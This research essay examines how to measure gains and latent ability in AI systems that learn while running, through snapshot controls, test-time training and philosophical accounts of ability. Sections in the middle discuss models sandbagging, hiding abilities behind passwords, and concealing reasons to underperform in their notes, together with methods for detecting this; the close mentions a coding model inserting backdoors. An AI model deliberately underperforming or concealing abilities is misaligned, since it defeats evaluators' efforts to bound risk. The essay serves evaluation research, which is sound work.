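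There is a modest parallel in language models. Cui and Sachan found that a model's performance improved when its fine-tuning curriculum prioritized problems it could solve only with help. The model's response to temporary help was thus a useful guide to what it would gain from training.

### Are gains too noisy to measure?

Critics have also objected that a gain is a poor measurement even when both tests are good. Every score includes some luck. Subtracting the first score from the second removes much of what the two have in common, which is mainly the person's stable ability, but leaves the luck from both. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences and not error. If two tests have the same spread and the same reliability ρ, and their scores have a correlation of r, the reliability of the gain is

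(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the gain score is only 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in gains is error. Cronbach and Furby concluded from arguments of this kind in 1970 that simple gain scores were of doubtful value.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, reply that the formula makes gains look as bad as possible, because it assumes that scores are equally spread out before and after teaching. Effective teaching often changes the spread. If most pupils know nothing about a subject beforehand, their scores will be close together, and teaching will separate the fast learners from the slow ones. Let λ be the standard deviation before teaching divided by the standard deviation after it. If the two tests are still equally reliable, the reliability of the gain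 becomes

(λ²ρ + ρ − 2λr) / (λ² + 1 − 2λr)

If the spread doubles, λ is 0.5, and the same values of ρ and r give a reliability of 0.55 instead of 0.33. Williams and Zimmerman add that some chance influences persist and affect both scores in the same way. Subtracting one score from the other partly cancels these influences, so the usual formulas underestimate reliability.

The objection also concerns ranking individuals. If every child gained exactly ten points, any differences between their measured gains would be error, so the measured gains would have zero reliability, yet a large study could still measure the average gain very precisely. An AI evaluator usually wants to know how much one system gained. She can measure that as precisely as her resources allow if she can repeat the test without changing the system.

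### What a snapshot adds

A snapshot is a saved copy of everything that determines a system's behaviour at one moment: its weights, memory and harness. A reset returns the system to that state. With a snapshot, an evaluator can test the same learner again from the same starting point. She can give the first test to one copy, discard it, and teach another copy that has never seen the test, which removes practice effects. She also doesn't need a separate group of similar learners, because she can observe directly what Elman and colleagues had to estimate. If Tolman and Honzik had had snapshots of their rats, they could have fed a copy of each rat on day 5 to see how much of the maze it knew, while the original went on wandering unfed.

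Suppose an agent has worked on a company's accounts for a week, taking notes as it goes, and its score on an accounting test has risen. An evaluator with full access could apply six controls, in this order:

1. **Snapshot and reset.** She saves the system before and after the week and gives each test question to a separate copy, so that one question cannot help with the next. She also reruns the week several times from the same start, because a different run may produce better or worse notes. For systems that update their weights, Song and colleagues recommend comparing a model that resets before each new fact with one whose updates accumulate. This separates what the model learned from a single interaction from its adaptation to everything it has read.
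2. **Emptied memory.** She deletes the notes from the later snapshot and leaves the rest alone. If the weights have changed as well, she can test old and new weights with old and new memory, in all four combinations.
3. **Memory of equal length from unrelated tasks.** She swaps in notes from, say, a week of booking travel. If some of the gain remains, it probably comes from general effects, such as familiarity with the tools or a habit of checking answers. The practice-only group in a human study has a similar purpose.
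4. **A blank learner given the same experience.** She gives the same notes or training to a system that lacks the ability. CompressARC, which starts from random weights, is the clearest case of such a learner. A language model with random weights couldn't read the notes, so in practice she would have to use a weaker model. If it does as well as the agent, the experience was enough to supply the ability. If it does badly, the agent contributed something of its own, though this may be better reading and not accounting.
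5. **Unseen transfer tasks.** She uses problems that need the same skill but differ in more than names and amounts. An agent that has learned to reconcile one company's books should be able to handle a company that organises its books differently.
6. **Delay.** She tests the agent again after more work. Time alone does nothing to a file, but an agent may condense its notes or overwrite its weights during another week of use.

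An evaluator can also rule out prior knowledge by asking about something that nobody could know in advance, such as the nonsense words in the reading test or the access codes that Song and colleagues invented.

### An invented example

Suppose the first three controls give these results:

| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh copy, before the week | 10% |
| After the week | 70% |
| After the week, with memory emptied | 10% |
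| After the week, with unrelated notes of equal length | 30% |

The whole gain of 60 points depends on the memory, because deleting it returns the score to 10%. The unrelated travel notes raise the score to 30%, so at most 20 points come from general effects. The true figure may be lower, because the travel notes may contain something useful for accounting, such as how to convert currencies. The remaining 40 points or so come from the specific content of the accounting notes.

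This calculation assumes that the unrelated notes did no harm. If they distracted the agent, the general effects could be larger than 20 points. On a test with 100 questions, chance could also move the difference between scores of 10% and 30% by about 10 points in either direction.

The shares need not add up in any case, because general effects and specific content can interact. Suppose the evaluator edits the accounting notes to remove all the general advice, leaving only facts about the accounts, and the agent scores 15%:

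| | Without accounting facts | With accounting facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Without general advice** | 10% | 15% |
| **With general advice** | 30% | 70% |

The facts add 5 points for an agent without the advice and 40 points for an agent with it, perhaps because the advice explains how to search the ledger and the facts are of little use to an agent that can't. The advice adds 20 points alone and 55 when the facts are already there. Adding the two separate effects gives 25 points, and adding the losses from removing each one gives 95, but the actual gain from both is 60. The evaluator could average the two values for each part, which gives 22.5 points for the facts and 37.5 for the advice. These averages add up to 60, but they are only a convention for dividing credit. The 40 points in the original calculation are what the facts add once the advice is in place.

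These scores also don't show whether the agent gained an ability. A note that explains the company's depreciation rules gives the agent information it could not have known, whereas a note that the marking program rejects answers with a dollar sign only removes an obstacle, although it is just as specific. The fourth and fifth controls help here. If a much weaker model scores 65% with the same notes, the notes supply nearly everything. If it scores 12%, the agent must have contributed a good deal itself, and if the agent also fails on a company with different rules, its gain was mostly information about one set of books. With enough questions, the evaluator could also estimate EDL, the number of generalizable bits the agent gained from its week.

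### A model that may be holding back

So far, the example assumes that the agent does its best on every test. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may have been able to score higher than 10% at the start. Psychologists who assess people with possible brain injuries face the same difficulty, since some patients exaggerate their problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes one of their methods, which uses multiple-choice questions. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 5 right must know many of the answers to avoid them.

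*Below-Chance Blindness* looked for below-chance scores in small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour options in particular positions rather than avoid the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly across four positions, a model that always picks the first option scores about 25%, the same as a model that is guessing. A more capable model might avoid right answers more systematically, but it might also predict that a below-chance score would reveal that it was underperforming on purpose.

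Another approach is to give the model help that contains no information about the task. If the score jumps, the ability was probably there already. Random noise is a good candidate, and *Below-Chance Blindness* cites work in which adding noise to a sandbagging model recovered hidden ability. Removing parts of the model is another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared honest and sandbagging behaviour to find the attention heads, small units within the attention layers, whose connections to other heads changed most. Switching these heads off raised the scores of sandbagging models and hardly affected honest performance. Deleting part of a network is unlikely to teach it anything new. However, the method needs examples of honest behaviour, and an evaluator may have none from a model that always holds back.

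A model's score can jump after training even if it was not sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance, whereas prompting was unreliable. But the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. Those models may have been answering in the wrong format or getting stuck in a loop, and a demonstration can fix either problem, revealing an ability the model already had.

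A sudden jump in performance can even come from learning something new, as when GPT-4o wrote itself a program for the Game of 24. The evaluator must therefore be sure that the help was uninformative. One demonstration seems too little to teach a whole subject, but it may be enough to teach a trick that solves every question in the test.

A gradual rise in scores suggests that the system is learning, because each new experience adds a little. But a model could also release a hidden ability slowly so that it looks newly learned, and training with very small steps may take a long time to remove even a simple obstacle to using an ability. If an agent learns each of 100 procedures suddenly but at a different time, its average score will still rise smoothly, so the evaluator should also look at the curves for individual tasks.

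Snapshots make the uninformative help more useful, because the evaluator can apply it to the system as it was before the week as well as after. In the invented cases below, the agent always scores 10% before the week without help:

| Before the week, with help | After the week, without help | After the week, with help | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 70% | The ability was hidden from the start |
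| 10% | 10% | 70% | The agent acquired the ability during the week but did not show it |
| 10% | 70% | 70% | The agent acquired the ability during the week and showed it |

The middle row is the pattern in Tolman and Honzik's maze experiment. It would be especially worrying in an agent that had learned something dangerous while working and then concealed it. An evaluator who tested only the later snapshot would get the same two scores in the first and second rows, so she could not tell whether the original model was dangerous. The table assumes the help works equally well on both snapshots. She can check this by deliberately hiding a different ability and trying the help on it.

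A system with persistent memory could also store its reasons for underperforming in its notes. If an agent has noted that high scores on chemistry tests lead to restrictions, emptying its memory might raise its score rather than lower it as usual, and reading the notes might show why. A reset also removes the agent's record of its earlier answers, so it can't consult them to keep its failures consistent when the evaluator presents the same test as an exam, a customer's request or routine work. The agent may still fail consistently if its weights dispose it to, so similar scores across these versions would not rule out deliberate underperformance.

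### Products that outsiders cannot reset

Most of these controls require access that a company's customers don't have. An outside evaluator usually can't save a snapshot of a closed product. She can open a new account or switch off the memory feature, but she has to trust the company to make sure nothing else carries over. The company may also change the weights or the harness during her tests.

Hidden state, such as private reasoning or a summary that the user can't read, is a separate difficulty. If the product keeps it, the evaluator can't check whether it already contains the answer to a test question, or edit it to separate general advice from specific facts. She can build up unrelated state by using another account for different work, but she can't confirm that the two accounts hold the same amount of state.

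Order effects are the easiest of these problems to reduce. If an early question may help with a later one, the evaluator can put the questions in a different random order for each account and average the results. This prevents any one order from determining the outcome, though earlier questions can still affect later answers.

She is then in much the same position as a psychologist testing schoolchildren. With 50 new accounts, she could randomly assign 25 to a week of accounting and 25 to a week of booking travel, then give them all the same test. The comparison would estimate the average effect of a week's relevant experience, but not what any single account could do at the start. If the company updated the model on Wednesday, a before-and-after comparison would be worthless, but the comparison between the two groups would still be fair as long as the update reached both at the same time.

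## What do philosophical accounts of ability say about a system that gains an ability when it is tested?

The simplest philosophical account of ability implies that a system can already do a task if it would learn the task during the test. More careful accounts separate being able to do something from being able to learn it, but they work only if part of the system is held fixed during the test, and philosophers disagree about which part. Snapshots of the system can't settle this disagreement, because they show when a system acquired an ability but not whether a system that acquires it halfway through an answer should count as having had it when the question was asked.

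### Succeeding if one tried

The traditional account is the conditional analysis. In the version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), S has the ability to do X if and only if S would do X if S tried. A pianist sitting silently at her piano can play a scale, because she would play one if she tried.

The conditional analysis has problems even in cases that involve no learning. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, which may remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so the conditional is true, but he is unable to take one because he cannot choose to. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is the opposite case. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false, yet she is able to sink such putts. Romy Jaster's account handles the golfer's case by requiring success only in a high enough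 proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to succeed. Evaluators of AI models do much the same when they report a success rate.

CompressARC, the network that starts each puzzle with random weights, raises a different difficulty for the conditional analysis. If someone gives it the puzzle Color the Boxes, it will usually produce the right answer after training on that puzzle. This conditional is true even before the network is given the puzzle, so the analysis implies that the random weights and the training program together can already solve it.

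### The electro-fink

Philosophers have discussed this structure in a debate about the closely related topic of dispositions, which are properties such as fragility and solubility. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) examine the view that an ability to do something just is a disposition to do it when trying, and find that this view has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

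The simple analysis of dispositions has the same form as the conditional analysis: a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. In his example, a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects contact with a conductor and instantly makes the wire live "for the duration of the contact" (quoted in *Minkish dispositions*). The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so it satisfies the conditional for being live even while it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it.

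Lewis argues in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that if the response takes some time, the machine only has to be quick, so the case does not require instant causation, which may seem far-fetched. A reversed electro-fink that acts before the current can electrocute anyone is no stranger than a circuit-breaker. A system that trains before it answers is even less far-fetched, since it may have minutes to change.

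Test-time training closely resembles the electro-fink case. The puzzle corresponds to the conductor, the training procedure to the electro-fink, and the trained weights to the live wire. The wire goes dead again after the contact, much as Akyürek and colleagues' system discards its adapter after each puzzle.

Test-time training differs from the electro-fink in two ways. A touch only triggers the electro-fink, whereas a puzzle's worked examples also supply the rule that the system needs. This strengthens the case that the system lacked the ability beforehand. But the training procedure is part of the learning system, while the electro-fink is a separate machine, which strengthens the case that the system already had the ability.

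*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, by Handfield and Bird, shows why it matters what we count as part of the system. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, even if a fail-safe mechanism would drop boron rods into it and stop the reaction. The combination of uranium, rods and mechanism does not have that disposition. In a learning system, the mechanism adds a response instead of preventing one. CompressARC's starting weights are not disposed to solve the puzzle, but the weights and the training procedure together are.

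Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, defend the simple analysis by saying that a wire attached to an electro-fink is live after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Lewis replies that an exact duplicate of the wire without the machine would clearly be dead, and that things with the same internal properties have the same dispositions. An evaluator can make this comparison for a model by loading the same weights into a harness that doesn't train them and seeing what they do.

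### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the idea of a conditional but added a clause. He assumed that a disposition has a causal basis, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. Leaving out one refinement, his analysis is:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x met s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause x to give r.

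An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A reversed electro-fink makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it. The wire still counts as live before it is touched, because it would conduct if it kept its present structure. An ordinary electro-fink makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it, but the wire counts as dead beforehand because it would not conduct with its present structure.

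The refinement concerns a glass that has half the properties it needs to break and would gain the other half if struck. The original half would help cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile while it has only that half. Lewis therefore requires B to be a complete cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned.

Llama on ARC resembles this half-fragile glass. The starting weights supply a general skill at inferring rules, and the training adds an adapter that suits one puzzle. If x is the starting weights alone, then under Lewis's analysis they have the ability to solve the puzzles that the model solved while frozen, but not those it solved only after training.

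For a system that keeps notes, the corresponding test is to make the notes read-only. Before GPT-4o saved its program for the Game of 24, its file contained nothing that would let it solve the puzzles reliably. After that, an evaluator could have frozen the file, set a new puzzle and expected a correct answer. The ability to solve the puzzles reliably belongs to the system that includes the file, because the saved program is not an intrinsic property of GPT-4o's weights. Lewis makes a similar point about Willie, a weak pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother, because its basis lies in the brother.

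The evaluator has to hold some of the system's state fixed and let the rest vary. Lewis considered holding all of an object's internal state fixed and rejected the idea, because a glass whose state could not change at all would not bend or vibrate when struck, and so would not break. Similarly, a language model can't compute an answer unless its activations change.

Someone applying Lewis's formula to an ordinary transformer can hold the weights fixed and let the activations change. Holding the weights fixed is much harder to justify for a test-time training (TTT) layer, because its fast weights are also its working memory. If the updates are part of producing an answer, as vibrations are part of how a struck glass breaks, then a system that contains its own training procedure had the disposition from the start. If the updates instead give the system a new basis, it lacked the disposition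 at the start. Lewis's formula doesn't determine which changes are of which kind, which is the main question for a system that learns as it runs.

The repaired analysis also remains open to older counterexamples from masking and mimicking, and Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, diagnoses why. Packing material masks a glass's fragility by preventing the break without altering the glass. A content filter similarly masks a model's ability by blocking its answers.

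### Can a fink be part of the thing itself?

Lewis's best-known fink is a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass remains fragile because the protection is outside it. Handfield and Bird think the glass would not be fragile if the sorcerer instead put the enchantment into it in advance. They compare two people who drink milk without discomfort. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his drink, while Jim's body makes its own, so nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant but has a built-in antidote.

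Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that the basis of a disposition is the thing's overall internal state, so a built-in fink changes the basis itself. Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara disagree. Clarke gives the example of a man with an internal condition that would sap his strength whenever he touched a heavy object, and says the man is strong until he touches one. Choi objects that by the same reasoning aluminium would be disposed to rust, because it has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust and is protected only by the oxide layer it forms.

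Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, suggests that part of the dispute comes from incomplete descriptions. A metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero but not disposed to break when dropped in a kitchen, and these are two different dispositions. Opposed dispositions can also coexist if neither has to manifest most of the time. For example, Clarke as a boy was able to run the length of a football field and score, but was also liable to drop the ball on the way.

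This debate bears on models with hidden abilities, such as Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models, in which the lock stays in the weights until someone removes it. On Handfield and Bird's view, such a model seems to lack the ability to do the task without the password. Kittle's approach lets us describe the model more usefully, as disposed to succeed with the password but not without it. An evaluator who wrote only "lacks the ability" would omit that a few demonstrations could restore it.

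The same argument applies in reverse to systems that learn. If the basis of a disposition is the system's overall internal state, then a system with a built-in procedure that would reliably solve a puzzle is already disposed to solve it, even if its weights are random. Philosophers who reject intrinsic finks can therefore distinguish "can do it" from "can come to do it" for the weights alone, but have trouble distinguishing them for a complete learning system.

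Choi describes a trick triangle that would become a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. He and Handfield accept that it is a triangle until then, because shape, unlike fragility, is not a disposition. Having weights that currently encode a puzzle's rule is arguably more like having a shape than like being fragile. One could then say that CompressARC was always disposed to give the right answer but did not yet contain the rule.

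### Learning grammar and knowing it

Aristotle's distinction between two kinds of potential knower fits these systems better than the wire does. In *On the Soul*, he compares three people: one who is ignorant of grammar but, being human, could learn it; one who knows grammar but isn't using it; and one who is using it now to recognise a particular letter A. The first two are both potential knowers, but the first has to change by learning, while the second can use her knowledge whenever she likes if nothing prevents her. Later philosophers call these two kinds of potential first and second potentiality.

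A modern version of this idea uses higher-order dispositions, which are dispositions to acquire dispositions. Unmagnetised iron doesn't attract iron filings, but a current in a coil around it can make it a magnet. Before it is given a puzzle, CompressARC is like the unmagnetised iron and the ignorant person. It differs from them in speed, because it acquires an ability and uses it within a single test.

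Applying Aristotle's distinction requires an observer to tell learning an ability from using it. That is easy with CompressARC, since Liao and Gu could watch the rule form over hundreds of training steps. It is harder with a model that reasons at length, because reasoning can involve both. A student who rederives a forgotten formula during an exam is using what she knows, but she is also learning the formula again.

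Philosophers draw a separate distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court still has the general ability to serve. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. A person who has never played has neither ability, however quickly she might learn. Similarly, a model trained to use a search engine keeps that general ability when it loses internet access. Reconnecting it lets it use the ability again without teaching it anything. An evaluator who described every failed test as a missing "specific ability" would confuse a model that lacks its tools with one that hasn't yet learned the skill.

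### When is a model trying?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds if it tries. Background conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing tokens. They use "tries" as shorthand to mean that the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, without implying that the model has a will.

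They propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer, 57, is correct, but the model would also give it for 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add. The evaluator discards such outputs and judges the model on the rest. The test also rules out memorised answers and lucky guesses.

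Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture. Fine-tuning therefore produces a different model, and its success is at most indirect evidence about the original, though the evidence is better if the tuning took very little computation. Prompting leaves the model the same and changes only the background conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training.

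Both proposals assume frozen weights, and both give odd results in some cases. A model that translates Kalamang with a grammar and example sentences in its prompt would pass the behavioural test, since its translations depend on what the sentences mean. It therefore succeeds under some background conditions, so on Harding and Sharadin's general definition it could translate Kalamang all along. They can avoid this result by asking about a narrower ability, such as translating when no grammar is available. *The Master Key Hypothesis* has the opposite problem. Its definition would class the programming ability in *The Elicitation Game* that only fine-tuning recovered as absent, although the researchers had hidden that ability in the model themselves.

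For CompressARC, training almost has to count as part of trying. The network's input is random noise, and the puzzle's colours reach it only through the training loss. With its weights frozen, its answer could not respond to a change in those colours, so by the behavioural test it would never try. Lu and Kankanhalli's Agentic-TTT is another strong case, because the system itself decides to train an adapter to answer a question. But when an evaluator fine-tunes a model from outside, the training is the evaluator's action and not part of the model's attempt.

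Harding and Sharadin suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all its evaluations. With per-puzzle training, the starting weights and the training procedure both stay fixed, so on that view one could treat the pair as the model and the weight updates as steps in its answer. But this brings back the original problem, because once trying includes learning, "it would succeed if it tried" is true of anything the system could learn in the time available.

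A proposed improvement to the conditional analysis has a similar weakness. To handle cases like Lehrer's man, Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues say that someone can do X if there is a practically available action such that, if she tried to do it, she would do X. Harding and Sharadin consider applying this account to a model whose safety training is so effective that it never tries to write hate speech. But if training on a topic for an hour is an available action, then on this account a system able to take it can already do whatever it would learn in that hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Mandelkern and colleagues don't reduce "practically available" to anything simpler, so their account doesn't settle whether training qualifies.

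### What each account holds fixed

The table applies the accounts to CompressARC just before it receives a puzzle that it would go on to solve.

| Account | What stays fixed during the test | Can it already solve the puzzle? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Nothing | Yes |
| Lewis's repair, for the weights alone | The starting weights | No |
| Lewis's repair, for the weights and training procedure together | The procedure and whatever else serves as the basis | Yes, if the updates are part of answering; no, if they create a new basis |
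| Handfield's view of built-in finks, for the whole system | Nothing inside the system; its basis is the overall state at the start | Yes |
| Aristotle's two potentialities | What the system has learned so far | No, but it can learn to |
| General and specific abilities | What the system has learned so far, while its opportunities vary | No, in either sense |
| Harding and Sharadin, with the model as weights and architecture | The weights and architecture | No |
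| Harding and Sharadin, with the training procedure as part of the model | The starting weights and the procedure | Yes |

Aristotle's distinction most directly separates "can do it" from "can come to do it", but applying it requires identifying what the system has learned. With Lewis's repair, an evaluator can test the distinction if she first specifies the system and the part of its state that must not change. For an agent with notes, she could freeze the weights and the notes file but let the agent reason for any length of time within one answer. She would then be treating that reasoning as use of an ability, even if the agent worked out something it had never known before.

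## How should latent ability be defined for a system that learns while it runs?

Under the most useful definition, a system has a latent ability at a given moment if a copy saved then can use the ability after brief help that contains almost no information about the task. The system's reach, meaning what it could do after more help or practice, is a separate property that usually matters more for safety. Several other definitions are defensible, and they conflict even in simple cases.

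### Five candidates

For a frozen model, it is clear enough what it means to say that the model has an ability it does not show under ordinary testing. For a system that changes during the test, "has" could mean at least five things:

1. Snapshot: the evaluator restores a saved copy, gives it uninformative help, freezes its weights and notes, and only then sets the task. The system had the ability if the copy succeeds.
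2. Whole system: the ability belongs to the weights, memory and harness together, as they ordinarily run now. Any learning that takes place during an answer counts as part of answering.
3. Reach: the system has the ability if it can get there through named interventions, such as 100 demonstrations or an hour of training, within a stated budget. Li and Liu's accessible support is a definition of this type.
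4. Curve: ability is a graph of performance against experience, and no single point on it is *the* ability.
5. Efficiency: what counts is how little a system needs in order to acquire a new skill.

François Chollet proposed the best-known efficiency measure in the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. His starting point was that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For one task and one course of training, and leaving out some weights, his measure is proportional to

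GD / (P + E)

Chollet defines priors (P), experience (E) and generalization difficulty (GD) using the shortest program that solves the task. P is the share of that program that the system's starting state supplies. E is the share that the system gets from data during training, so irrelevant or familiar data don't add to E. GD is the share that neither the starting state nor the best solution to the training examples would supply. If two systems reach the same skill with the same GD, the one with half the combined P and E scores twice as high. The full measure averages over many courses of training and many tasks.

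No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, so evaluators can't calculate the measure directly. ARC is a practical substitute. It is meant to control for priors by using only concepts that people grasp without special training, which Liao and Gu list as objects, goals, counting, basic geometry and topology. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a player takes, as a rough measure of experience.

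Efficiency is probably not what anyone means by an ability. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses Chollet's paper through a dialogue. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The other doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. The same doubt applies more strongly to latent ability, because a slow learner may already have more unused ability than a fast learner that knows nothing yet. P is the part of Chollet's formula closest to latent ability, since a system with a high P and a low score already contains most of a solution that it isn't using.

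### The same five cases

The table applies each definition to five systems from earlier sections, before each one has shown the ability. The password-locked model has not received its password. Llama has been given an ARC puzzle that it solves only after test-time training. GPT-4o is about to start the Game of 24 with an empty notes file. CompressARC is about to receive Color the Boxes, and AlphaZero has not yet played its first practice game of chess. The entries are judgements, and some were hard to decide.

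| System | Snapshot | Whole system | Reach | Curve | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model | Yes | Not without the password | Yes, with a few demonstrations | Sudden jump | No credit for a skill it already had |
| Llama, reset after each puzzle | Probably not | Yes | Yes, with minutes of training | Rises within a puzzle, flat from one puzzle to the next | Moderate: few examples, but vast earlier training |
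| GPT-4o with notes | Probably | Not yet | Yes, with some practice puzzles | Sudden jump | Little credit, since it could already program |
| CompressARC | No | Yes | Yes with 2,000 training steps, no with 50 | Rises within a puzzle, flat from one puzzle to the next | High on the puzzles it solves |
| AlphaZero | No, if the help must be brief | No | Yes, with millions of games | Long climb | Low per game, but high by Chollet's formula |

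CompressARC and AlphaZero both start from random weights, but under the whole-system definition only CompressARC can already do its task, and only because of when it learns. CompressARC trains after it receives the question, so its training counts as part of answering. AlphaZero trains before anyone challenges it to a game, and an untrained copy plays badly. If a developer repackaged AlphaZero to train from scratch whenever someone asked for a game, it too would count as already able to play well, although training would long delay its first move.

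The whole-system definition also misses the password-locked model, the case that safety evaluators worry about most. The definition suits a customer who wants to know what a product will do tomorrow, but not someone who wants to know what it might do once a stranger finds the password.

GPT-4o gets a "probably" under the snapshot definition, even though it solved few of the puzzles without the file, because it wrote the saved program itself. A fresh copy told only to solve problems by writing code might well do the same, provided that the harness let it run the code. That instruction contains a little information, but far less than the program does. An evaluator could test this on a few hundred fresh copies.

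AlphaZero shows why the snapshot definition needs the word "brief". An instruction to practise against itself contains nothing about chess beyond the rules. If the evaluator let a snapshot with random weights follow that instruction for millions of games, then froze it and tested it, the snapshot would count as having latent chess ability. So even uninformative help must allow too little computation for the system to work out the skill. A minute of ordinary reasoning seems brief and a million games does not, but reasonable people could disagree about CompressARC's 20 minutes on one graphics card.

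GPT-4o and the password-locked model look the same on a graph of performance against experience. Both jump after very little experience, GPT-4o because it worked something out and the password-locked model because training removed a lock. A curve is good evidence about how a system changes, but the evaluator still has to find out why. She also has to choose how to measure experience. The curves for Llama and CompressARC are flat if experience is measured in puzzles attempted, because both systems start afresh on each puzzle, but they rise if it is measured in training steps on one puzzle.

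Two results in the efficiency column are surprising. A model that hides a fully developed skill in making weapons would get no credit for it, which is reasonable for measuring intelligence but would be disastrous if the aim were to measure danger. AlphaZero also scores well on Chollet's formula as written, even though it needs far more games than any human. Its practice games follow from the rules and the learning algorithm, so they add almost nothing to E. Like the measures that Finzi and colleagues criticised, the formula doesn't count the computation used.

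Under the reach definition, every system in the table has the ability, given enough demonstrations or training. Saying that a system has the ability is therefore almost uninformative, but how much demonstration or training it needs is very informative. A few demonstrations, 2,000 training steps and several million games are very different obstacles to someone who wants the ability.

The snapshot definition fits the word "latent" best, because only that definition separates what a system had at the start from what it worked out or took in later. Evaluators also need the reach definition when they make decisions about risk, because a harmful ability that a system acquires in an afternoon is as harmful as one it had at the start.

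### What an ability claim has to state

Most of these disagreements disappear once a claim about an ability states its conditions. Besides the task and the score, it needs six:

- Starting state: which weights, notes and harness the system began with.
- Help: what people or software gave the system, and how much of that was information about the task. A password and a worked solution can be the same length.
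- Computation: how many attempts, training steps or hours the system had.
- Experience: what the system met on the way, including practice that it made for itself.
- Reset: what the evaluator wiped between tasks, and what carried over.
- Time of measurement: whether the score describes the system before, during or after the experience, and on what date.

The choice of test questions can matter as much as any of these. CompressARC solves 20% of ARC's evaluation puzzles but 34.75% of its training puzzles, even though it doesn't train on either set as a whole.

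Using the results that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra, a complete claim would read as follows:

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 98.6% on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, in a test that cost $17,332. The harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, but gave it no information about the rules or the goal. The model's only experience of a game came from its own actions in that game, and nothing it worked out carried over to the next one. The score covers each game from the first action to the last. On 96% of levels, the model took fewer actions than the median person who completed the level.

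This claim is that Astra could learn to play and win such games, not that it already knew how to play any of them. The cost is only a stand-in for computation, since prices change. The comparison with people also depends on the conditions, because the human players had no scratch pad and could not run code. ARC Prize makes this point about a different harness, in which Astra could run programs, and treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

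### Do so many conditions empty the concept?

One might object that an ability with six conditions attached is no longer an ability. People say that someone can swim without specifying the water temperature or her last meal. If every claim holds only under its own conditions, "can" may no longer mean anything, and evaluators might as well just list test results.

But many useful properties depend on conditions. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 93°C at an altitude of 2,000 metres. People still say that water has a boiling point, and they mention the pressure only when it makes a difference. Abilities can work the same way. With the harness described in the claim above, Astra scored almost the same at every level of reasoning effort, so the claim could omit the effort without misleading anyone. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the score depended so heavily on effort that a claim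 omitting it would be useless.

A list of test results also covers only the cases that someone has tested. To claim that a system has an ability is to predict that another copy, under the same conditions, will succeed on new tasks of the same kind, and that prediction can turn out false.

The objection does succeed against anyone who chooses the conditions after seeing the results. A developer who can freely choose the help and budget could show that almost any system can do almost anything, or that a dangerous model can do very little. An evaluator can prevent this by writing down the conditions before the test. She still can't directly compare systems she tested under different conditions, which is a real drawback.

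### Ability as a ceiling on risk

Safety evaluators mostly care about latent ability because they want an upper bound. If a determined effort to bring out a dangerous ability fails, they want to conclude that nobody else will succeed either, and that the model won't suddenly show the ability in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability as such a bound, a number that limits how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

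Suppose a company worries that a coding model might insert backdoors (hidden means of access) into its software. It chooses a measure, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole deployment. It sets up programming tasks similar to those in real use, has a red team (people who play the attacker) get the model to behave as badly as it can on them, and extrapolates cautiously from the results to the deployment.

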